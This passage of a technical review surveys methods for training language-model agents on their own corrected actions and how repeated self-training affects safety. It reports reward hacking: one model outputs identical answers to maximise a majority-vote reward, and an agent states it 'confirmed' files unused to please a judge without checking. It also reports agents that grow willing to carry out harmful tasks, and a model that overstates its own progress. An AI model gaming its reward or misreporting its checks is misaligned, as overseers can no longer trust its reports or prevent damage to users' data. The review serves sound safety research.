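GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to a question and gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on how that answer scored against the others. SDPO matched GRPO's final score after sampling a quarter as many answers. It did about equally well with a frozen teacher, so its lead over fine-tuning doesn't depend on a teacher that improves during training. When the teacher changed exactly as the student did, SDPO did much worse, scoring 36.1%, and training eventually broke down.

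The student's score also depends on what information the teacher is given. The student scored 39.9% when the feedback included only error messages, and 48.3% when it also included a successful answer from another of the student's attempts. Adding the student's failed attempt to this feedback lowered the score to 44.5%. Before training, a teacher given the failed attempt produced an answer with the same test output 30% of the time, compared with 10% for a teacher that wasn't. A developer who wants a different action may get better results by giving the teacher a description of the failure instead of the failed attempt itself.

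SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback. It clearly beat GRPO with larger Qwen3 models, barely beat it with small ones, and did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On a test of choosing the right tool call, SDPO scored 68.5% and GRPO 67.7% with Qwen3-8B, but with Olmo3-7B SDPO scored 62.1% and GRPO 65.0%. The test involved single tool calls, and Hübotter and colleagues leave longer agent tasks to future work.

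### Second attempts after feedback

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, do train on full revised answers, but they use the bad ones as well as the good ones. The student, Llama 3.1 8B, answers a question and receives a critique from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. It then writes a second answer $y_1$. Training changes the probability of $y_1$ given the original question alone, with the weight

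$$A = R(y_1) - \bar R_0,$$

where $R(y_1)$ is the reward for the second answer and $\bar R_0$ the average reward for several first answers to the same question. A revision that beats the usual first answer becomes more probable, and one that falls short becomes less so.

The more usual choice, comparing each revision with other revisions, works badly when feedback is effective. If 95% of revisions are correct, all eight revisions in a group will be correct about two thirds of the time. Each revision's score then equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from that group, even if its first answers are still wrong.

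On a logic puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, the share of correct first answers rose from 5.8% to 80.2%, compared with 37.3% for GRPO without critiques. The gains in mathematics were small, with 54.8% on MATH500 compared with 52.6% for GRPO. A third method rewarded both answers but left the critique in the input. The model learned to use critiques but not to do without them, so only 35.2% of its first answers on the puzzle were correct, which is no better than with GRPO.

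Song and colleagues also trained the student to predict the critique of its first answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. This raised the puzzle score further, to 88.0%. The method resembles implicit world modelling, except that the student predicts a critic's response instead of the environment's.

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best agent results. In its method, ERL, the environment scores the model's first attempt. If the attempt fails, the model receives the outcome, writes a reflection critiquing the attempt, and tries again from the start. ERL uses reinforcement learning to train the model on both attempts and the reflection, and also fine-tunes it on successful second attempts with the reflection removed. Unlike Reflexion, ERL changes the model's weights.

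Two of the test tasks are small grid games, Sokoban and FrozenLake, in which the agent has to work out the rules by playing. The third, HotpotQA, asks questions that require several searches. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | ERL | ERL without written reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
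| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Olmo3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The last column gives results for when the model saw the record of its first attempt and a general request to do better. For Qwen in Sokoban, this was enough to produce about two thirds of the rise from 0.06 to 0.87, so a large part of the improvement came from the second attempt itself. Written reflection still helped in every case.

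The four methods divide the work as follows:

| Method | Who finds the fault | Who writes the new action | Who accepts it | Which model is trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, explanations | Nobody; the expert's action counts as better | The expert; the policy writes the explanation | Nobody; the expert counts as right | Open models, mainly 3B to 8B |
| Hübotter and colleagues (SDPO) | Tests and error messages | Nobody; the policy with feedback re-rates its own tokens | Nobody | Mainly Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B |
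| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | The policy, after the critique | A reward from an answer checker or a judge model | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Shi and colleagues (ERL) | The environment's score | The policy, after its own reflection | The environment's score | Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B |

### When the teacher acts on missing facts

All of these methods give the model information during training that it won't have once deployed. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) uses the established term *privileged information* for any such signal, including reference solutions, hindsight about failures and guidance for the task. The model learns to act as if it had this information even when it doesn't.

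Suppose the teacher in the disk example is given the record of an earlier attempt, in which the agent listed `old_data`, found only duplicate files and deleted the folder safely. Because the record already shows what the folder contains, the teacher recommends deleting it without listing it again, which is correct for this folder. But the student isn't given the record, so it learns that it can delete an old folder without checking what is inside.

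Mixing in folders that turned out to be important doesn't solve the problem. Assume that 80% of old folders are expendable and the rest are in use, and that the teacher always knows which is which. The student sees the same input in both cases, so it has to settle on one set of probabilities. If it fine-tunes on the teacher's text, the best it can do is the weighted average of the teacher's probabilities. If it minimises the SDPO divergence, it ends up with their weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one:

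| Action | Teacher, expendable folder | Teacher, folder in use | Student after fine-tuning | Student after SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Leave alone | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| List the contents | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The teacher deletes 1% of the folders in use, and the student deletes 72% of them. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Both versions of the student rarely list a folder's contents, the only action that would show them what to do, because the teacher they learn from already knows the answer and never needs to look. Judging the teacher's actions by their outcomes won't catch the problem either, because nearly every action was right for the folder it was applied to.

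Zhang and colleagues' published training data contains such explanations. In one example, a customer-service agent has to look up a customer by name and postcode. The model justifies the lookup by saying it "has produced a valid user ID outcome" and quotes the ID, although the agent hasn't made the lookup yet. The model knew the ID only because the researchers had already run the lookup. Training on this text teaches the model to state an ID before looking it up.

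In another example, the user wants a log file moved into a new directory called `archive`. According to the explanation, creating the directory is redundant because it already exists. That fact is missing from the situation as published but appears in the result of an alternative that listed the files. If the directory didn't exist, moving the log file to `archive` on an ordinary Unix system would rename the file `archive`, and moving a second file there would overwrite the first.

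One part of the tool-call test measures something close to unjustified confidence, using tasks in which the user leaves out a necessary detail and the agent should ask for it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama handled 10.7% of these correctly after imitation, 10.7% after learning to predict results and 6.7% after training on explanations. The 3-billion-parameter Llama improved from 6.7% after imitation to 14.7% after training on explanations. The percentages are consistent with a set of 75 tasks, which would make the decline three tasks and the improvement six. These results are too noisy to show a general effect, but a higher overall success rate doesn't guarantee that the agent asks when it should.

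### Measurements from mathematics

The clearest measurements come from mathematics, where Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted ten words that often signal doubt or checking, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 difficult problems along with different amounts of help:

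| What the model saw besides the problem | Share correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a correct solution | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it had written after seeing the full solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. When the model had written them without help, its score on AIME24, a mathematics competition, changed little, from 54.8% to 51.0%. When it had written them with the full solution in view, its AIME24 score fell to 20.2%, and its score on the easier MATH500 fell from 92.2% to 65.5%.

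The two sets of answers also differed greatly in length, so the loss may come from missing steps as well as missing expressions of doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test in which models did not see the solutions. The researchers told the models to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, then fine-tuned each model on 800 correct answers. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for another. With starting scores this low, the drops could be due to chance, but their direction agrees with Kim's result.

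Correcting the student's own text doesn't prevent the loss. When Kim and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with SDPO and the full solution, its AIME24 score fell by about 40% in relative terms, whereas training with GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%.

This seems to contradict Hübotter and colleagues, who praise SDPO because its answers are more accurate than GRPO's and, on average, less than a third as long. Kim and colleagues confirm that SDPO works in chemistry. They explain that doubt is unnecessary when the test questions closely resemble the training questions, but valuable when a new problem requires the model to detect its own mistakes. The effect may also depend on the model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, cites experiments in which the same privileged information reduced the performance of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative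 terms, but helped models trained only to follow instructions.

Another distinction, between facts that hold in every task and facts that vary, probably matters more for agents. In Sokoban, the agent doesn't know the rules at first, but they are the same in every game, so it can safely learn them from a reflection and act on them later. Whether an old folder is in use differs from one computer to the next. A model can learn that junctions point to other locations, but it can't learn the contents of a folder it hasn't seen, and training it on actions that depend on those contents teaches it to guess.

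### Giving the teacher less

The most direct remedy is to weaken the cue. When Kim and colleagues showed the SDPO teacher only the final write-up of the solution, the student's scores fell less, though they stayed below those of the untrained model. *Search-E1* (2026), a method for search agents, goes further. Its teacher sees an outline of the searches from another attempt at the same question, but never the retrieved evidence or the final answer, so it can pass on a better way of searching without revealing what the search found. In the disk example, the teacher would see that another attempt listed the folder and compared the files before deciding, but not the result of the comparison, so it would still have a reason to check the files.

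*A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) lists other adjustments, including hiding part of the solution from the teacher and learning how much to reveal. In mathematics, one method reverses the training signal and pushes the student away from the informed teacher. This variety suggests that there is no standard solution yet.

A developer can also keep the full cue and reject corrections that depend on it, as SafeBranch's filter did. To help catch explanations like the one with the customer's ID, the developer could simply search the text for names, numbers and file paths that appear in the results but not in the situation.

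### Trying out unsafe alternatives

The experiments in this section showed gains in task success or answer quality, but none scored agents on whether they avoided harm. An agent that finishes more tasks may also delete more files. SafeBranch and AutoSafe did measure safety, but they relied on simulators and a stronger model's help. It is reasonable to expect that training on outcomes would also improve safety if those outcomes included the damage an agent caused, but the evidence so far doesn't show this.

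Collecting the outcome of an unsafe action requires running it. The alternatives that Zhang and colleagues list include "Buy Now" in the shop and, in the task with the log file, the command `rm`, which deletes files. Both were harmless because the shop and the file system were simulated. For ALFWorld alone, learning to predict results took eight alternatives in each of 21,031 situations, or about 168,000 extra actions. If one in a thousand of these had destroyed something on a real computer, collecting the training data would have caused about 168 such losses.

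The comparison also requires every alternative to start from the same situation, which means undoing each action before trying the next. Zhang and colleagues note that most real environments for language agents lack reliable simulators and standard ways to reset. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) describes restoring an earlier state by replaying the actions that led to it. This works in a game such as Sokoban, but on a live system a replay would send the same emails again and could not bring back a folder that an earlier alternative had deleted. SDPO avoids part of this problem because it never runs the alternative. The first action still has to run, unless a monitor stops it and supplies the feedback instead.

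For the disk agent, a developer could run the alternatives on a disposable copy of the disk. The copy has to be complete, because links to the originals would expose the live files, as happened to the developer with the 614 junctions. It also has to show any harm the actions cause. If the simulator treats a junction as an ordinary folder, it will report that the deletion freed space and damaged nothing, and the agent will learn from a false result. A developer can try actions that are easy to reverse, such as moving or renaming a folder, on a real system if nothing else is using the files.

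## What repeated rounds of self-training do to errors

A simulator that treats a junction as an ordinary folder misleads the agent every time a developer uses the simulator, and so does a judge with a consistent fault. If the developer uses the same judge in repeated rounds of training, the effect of its wrong verdicts can compound.

### Three rounds with the same judge

Under the selection rule, judging multiplies the odds of safe to unsafe data by $a/b$, the ratio of the judge's acceptance rates for safe and unsafe actions. Suppose that training makes the policy reproduce the accepted data exactly, and that the next round's proposals come from this policy. If a share $q$ of the first proposals is safe, the odds after $k$ rounds are

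$$\frac{q}{1-q}\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{k}.$$

The table applies this to a judge whose ratio is 3 in ordinary situations and 2/3 in a blind spot covering a tenth of all situations. It shows the percentage of actions that are safe.

| Situations | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 82 | 93 | 98 |
| Blind spot | 60 | 50 | 40 | 31 |
| All | 60 | 79 | 88 | 91 |

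Over three rounds, average safety improves each time, but safety in the blind spot roughly halves. The share of unsafe actions that occur in the blind spot rises from a tenth to about three quarters. If the developer continues, the average peaks at just under 92% in the fourth round and then falls gradually towards 90%, as the policy becomes almost perfectly safe elsewhere and almost always unsafe in the blind spot.

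Real training can differ from this calculation in several ways. A policy that learns to inspect ordinary folders may start inspecting folders with links too, which would slow or reverse the decline, and bad habits can spread in the other direction. Each updated policy also reaches new situations, the developer may add data from outside the loop, and the judge can change, especially if it is the policy itself. The calculation also leaves out the cue, and a good cue can make up for a bad judge. If asking for a safer action doubles the odds of getting one, the odds grow by a third per round even with a judge whose ratio is 2/3.

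Repeated rounds can make the policy worse in three ways. It can concentrate on what it already favoured, lose the variety that later rounds need, or learn to satisfy the judge without doing the task. We can't tell which of these is happening from a falling test score alone.

### Concentration on what the model already favours

Self-training can improve a model even though it adds no outside information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains this as *sharpening*, in which training makes knowledge already in the model easier to access. A model can often judge answers more easily than it can produce good ones, so training can shift probability towards the answers that the model itself scores highly.

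The case they analyse in detail uses the simplest possible score, the logarithm of the probability that the original model $\pi_0$ gives to a response $y$. Reinforcement learning on this score, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model, leads to

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, sharpening squares every probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the disk agent deletes `old_data` with probability 0.60, leaves it alone with probability 0.35 and lists its contents with probability 0.05. Sharpening changes these to about 0.74, 0.25 and 0.005. The agent becomes more decisive, but it almost never lists the contents, which is the safest way to make progress.

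Sharpening therefore helps only if the responses the model scores highest are also the best ones for the task. This is an assumption of the theory, but it has some empirical support. In tests with seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 sampled responses often gave better results than ordinary word-by-word generation.

The other condition is *coverage*, meaning that the original model must already produce the favoured response often enough for sampling to find it. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this with

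$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^\star(x)$ is the most probable complete response. If that response has a probability of 1% for every input, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 100. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to this figure for any method that only samples from the original model and evaluates its probabilities. Reinforcement learning that actively explores can get around the limit under further assumptions. But $y^\star$ is the model's favourite, which may be unsafe. The theorems describe when training will reach it and leave open whether a developer should want it to.

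Majority-vote training rewards a model for agreeing with the most common of its own answers. According to a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), this makes the probability of the answer the model initially favours approach 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Loss of variety

A judge can only improve a policy that still produces both good and bad actions. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, make this one of three conditions for improvement. The model's outputs must vary in quality, the judge must tell better from worse, and training must reproduce the selected data closely. If $J(\pi_t)$ is the average quality of the policy in round $t$, the three combine into

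$$J(\pi_{t+1}) - J(\pi_t) \;\ge\; \text{gap}_t - \varepsilon_{\text{update}}.$$

The *generation–verification gap* is the amount by which selection raises average quality before any training, and $\varepsilon_{\text{update}}$ is the quality lost when training copies the selected data. For a judge that accepts or rejects, the gap is the "verifier gain" that Lu and colleagues measured. The gap is positive whenever the judge's weighting increases with true quality for every input, a condition that fails in a blind spot.

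Song, Zhang and colleagues repeated the process with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on school maths problems. Each model generated answers, judged whether each was correct after some reasoning, and trained on those it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. When the 7-billion-parameter model instead scored each answer by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", the gap nearly vanished after one round.

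The figures of 82%, 93% and 98% are therefore optimistic, because they depend on $a/b$ staying constant. If it fell from 3 to 1.5 and then to 1.1, safety in ordinary situations would reach 82%, 87% and 88%. Some of the early gain can also be superficial. In the first round, the accuracy of the two smaller models rose by more than the gap because fine-tuning had taught them the required answer format.

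The researchers tracked variety with *pass@k*, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. From round to round, it rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$. The model gave its usual answer more reliably but stopped producing some correct answers it had previously produced only occasionally. Song, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may fail to recognise rare correct answers when it judges them.

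If the disk agent's rate of using the listing command fell from 5% to 0.5%, a developer who looked only at single attempts would see little difference. But the chance that at least one of ten samples includes the command would fall from 40% to 5%, and even a good judge can't accept an action that the agent never proposed. This can happen even when every accepted action is safe. If the training data contains only requests for confirmation, because those were the easiest to accept, the agent may stop listing folders altogether.

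On some tasks, models gain almost nothing from selecting among their own answers, even in the first round. On factual questions, the gap was below one percentage point for Qwen-2 models of every size tested. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained anything, so a small model may be unable to improve by judging itself even when answers are easy to check.

### Learning to satisfy the judge

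Concentration makes the outputs that were most likely at first even more likely. Training can also lead the model to outputs that were initially unlikely but that the judge scores highly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tracked this second effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At every step, the model answered each of 16 maths problems 32 times. The most common answer to each problem counted as correct, and every matching answer received a reward of 1.

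The self-trained model roughly doubled its starting accuracy on held-out competition problems at its peak, whichever of three problem sets it trained on. On two of the sets, it matched the peak of a model trained with the real answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the final performance of the model trained with real answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while the other model kept improving.

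The reward and the divergence from the original model both jumped when the accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote a nearly random string of text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This is the best possible strategy under this reward, because 32 identical answers always agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports two such errors by a 3-billion-parameter model at step 846. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Both times, all its other attempts also answered 0, so it received the full reward. If training had only concentrated the model's answers, it would have become more confident in 68.4 grams.

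The decline is common but not inevitable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same sharp fall under majority voting for three Qwen models, but a variant that also uses rephrased questions kept the vote's accuracy stable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unclear when training without labels works, and notes that some reported gains may come from test questions the model had already seen.

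A majority vote is easy to exploit because the policy controls every vote. A judge model is harder to exploit, but the incentive is the same. If the disk agent's judge tends to accept deletions that follow a sentence such as "I have confirmed that these files are unused", training will make that sentence more common, whether or not the agent has confirmed anything. Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem without any training. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly revised a text meant to include about 30 given concepts, its true coverage levelled off at roughly 20% after about the fifth revision, and its estimate of its progress rose much faster than its actual progress.

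### Agents that train themselves

The experiments so far used mathematics and short texts. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how safety changes when agents or their underlying models improve themselves. In one of the systems they tested, Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding tasks and solves them, and a program checks the solutions by running the code. All the Absolute-Zero models they tested became less safe, as did a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on planning tasks that another system had generated.

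The researchers also ran Absolute-Zero themselves for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and tested the models on HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe answers declined gradually over the run. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one trained model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the run.

Another system, SEAgent, trains a computer-use agent on increasingly difficult tasks derived from the agent's failures. In the researchers' tests, the agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before this training, but followed such instructions and clicked on the sites afterwards.

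Abrupt changes also occurred in a system that stored experiences in memory without updating its weights. A simulated customer-service agent dealt with users for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. It remained stable until round 60, when it became unsafe. In the preceding ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Ten requests are a small test, but the logs make this explanation credible. In weight training, a similar error would probably need more than one example to have this effect.

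These results don't directly test repeated training on corrected actions. Nobody asked Absolute-Zero's models for safer alternatives, and the program that ran their code checked only whether it worked, not what it was for. The decline shows that safety can fall over repeated rounds of training when no step selects for safe behavior. Some of the models were also base models, which hadn't received a chat model's safety training and so had less trained-in safety to lose.

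AutoSafe and SafeBranch selected for safety but collected their corrections once, before training. ERL trains agents over many updates, but its experiments measured only task success. The blind-spot calculation therefore remains a prediction about such agents.

### A loop with separate evaluators

A loop that does select for safety can improve it over several rounds, at least in chat. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, developed Self-MOA for four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on 15,582 harmful questions and answers to remove their existing safety training, and then ran 15 rounds of the following steps:

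1. Two helper models expand a set of harmful requests and disguise their purpose.
2. The chat model writes several replies to each request.
3. Llama-Guard-3 scores the replies for safety and another model, UltraLM-13B, scores them for helpfulness.
4. The system forms preference pairs from replies with different scores and keeps requests that produced an unsafe but helpful reply as material for new attacks.
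5. Once about 1,000 pairs have accumulated, the chat model trains on them with a version of DPO that combines both scores, giving safety a weight of 0.99.

The models went through five to eight training stages. The abstract reports a 12.41% improvement in safety without giving the baseline. In the detailed results, safety scores on harmful requests improved by 41.2% on average over the models stripped of their safety training, and by 17.1% over models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled pairs. Helpfulness on harmless requests was 4.1% lower than for the stripped models.

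The tests used different scoring models from those in the loop, so the chat models are less likely to have merely learned to score well with one set of scorers. Human raters also preferred the models trained with Self-MOA to those trained on the human-labelled pairs, by 7.94% for safety and 2.67% for helpfulness. This evidence is stronger than that from most of the agent experiments.

The model had just lost its safety training, so it had a lot of room to improve, and Saha and colleagues warn that results may differ for models that are already safe. They also describe the gains as improvements in safety as the evaluators define it. Llama-Guard-3 did not change between rounds, so the policy could not weaken it, but any type of harm it could not detect would have gone undetected in all 15 rounds. This risk is greater for agents, because the harm a command does is often not visible in the command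 itself.

The four loops divide the work as follows:

| Method | Who finds the fault | Who writes the new output | Who accepts it | Which model is trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song, Zhang and colleagues | The policy, when it judges its answers | The policy | The policy | Qwen-1.5, 7B to 72B |
| Shafayat and colleagues | A majority vote of the policy's answers | The policy | The same vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
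| Shao and colleagues, Absolute-Zero | A program that runs the code; nobody checks safety | The policy | The same program | Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B |
| Saha and colleagues (Self-MOA) | Llama-Guard-3 and UltraLM-13B | The policy | The same two evaluators | Four chat models, 1B to 2B |

### The same decline with other people's data

Shao and colleagues compared each model with its earlier version, so the decline in safety may have little to do with who wrote the training data. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained five models on existing sets of harmless web and coding tasks, which the models had not written themselves. They then tested the agents on ordinary and harmful tasks. The table shows part of the results, in per cent before and after training:

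| Model and type of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

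All five models completed more harmful tasks after training. Greater skill explains part of this, because an agent that can operate a website can also operate it for a harmful purpose. Qwen refused slightly more web tasks than before but completed four times as many of the harmful ones. Llama and Gemini refused much less often, which greater skill doesn't explain.

Hahm and colleagues trace the change to the first words of the response. In the web tests, every refusal by the original Llama model began with "I cannot". Training on thousands of examples in which the agent starts working immediately makes such openings unlikely. Forcing the trained agent to begin with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful web task, but also cut its success on ordinary tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%. Openings found by an automatic search raised refusals in web tasks by an average of 68.3 percentage points, with only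 a small loss of performance.

So at least some of the decline in self-trained agents probably comes from training on agent tasks in general. This means that training on corrected actions could make an agent more willing to carry out harmful requests, even if every correction is safe. Agent data doesn't always have this effect. AutoSafe's training examples included agents declining dangerous tasks, and its agents became safer. Neither study separated the effect of agent tasks from the effect of self-written data. That would require training one model on self-written data and another on the same amount of data from elsewhere, for the same tasks.

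### The evidence for different remedies

The best evidence supports checks from outside the training loop. Shafayat and colleagues' model kept improving in accuracy when trained with the correct answers, but training on votes among its own answers to the same problems led to collapse. Song, Zhang and colleagues found that selecting answers improved results more when a more capable model judged them. Combining judgments also helps a little. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, selection produced gains of 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points with each of three judging methods alone, and 3.7 points when only answers that passed all three were accepted.

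However, an outside check protects only against errors in what it measures. Absolute-Zero had a reliable outside check on its code, but its models still became less safe.

When no outside check is available, freezing the judge seems better than updating it with the policy. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model choose all the answers by vote in advance, then trained on those fixed labels. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as voting with the current model. The frozen model's mistakes remain in the labels, but the policy can't raise its reward by making all its answers agree. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse considerably, but this is less useful for safety, where the difficult situations are the ones that need correcting.

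Fresh human labels are a sensible way to measure $a$ and $b$ again after each round, but there is less direct support for using them as training data. Training on Self-MOA's automatically scored pairs worked better than training on a much larger human-labelled set. However, the human-labelled set was fixed in advance, while Self-MOA's pairs targeted each model's current weaknesses. Saha and colleagues did not test human labels collected to target those weaknesses.

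A common recommendation for preventing model collapse is to keep the original data, and DAgger likewise keeps the data from every earlier round. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far the findings on collapse apply to reinforcement learning. The calculation at the start of this section suggests how retained data could help. Suppose a fifth of the training data for the blind spot consists of examples that people have confirmed as safe. After the first round, the self-written part is 50% safe, so the mixture is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 = 60\%$ safe, and the decline never begins. If the confirmed share is only a tenth, safety still falls, but to 46% after three rounds instead of 31%. The retained examples have to come from the blind spot, because an agent trained on thousands of confirmed examples with ordinary folders could still get worse at folders with links.

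Tests aimed at a suspected blind spot are much more sensitive than general ones. In a general test of 200 situations, only about 20 would come from the blind spot. The fall there from 60% to 31% would lower the overall score by 3 points, while improvements elsewhere would raise it by far more. A test with 100 situations involving links would have a standard error of about 5 points and would probably reveal the decline by the second round. The developer has to suspect the blind spot before building such a test, and must keep the test out of the training data.

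Stopping early works well in mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best at that point, because it peaked at nearly the same step on all of them. When no labels are available, a sudden jump in reward or in divergence from the original model can signal collapse, although in these experiments the jump happened at the same time as the collapse.

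The rule for when to stop training needs a separate minimum score for each kind of situation in which a mistake would be serious, such as deleting folders that contain links. A single stopping point suits a failure that affects all situations at once, but in the three-round example, ordinary situations improve throughout while the blind spot gets worse from the first round. A developer who stopped at the best average score would continue to round four, by which time only 23% of the actions in the blind spot would be safe.
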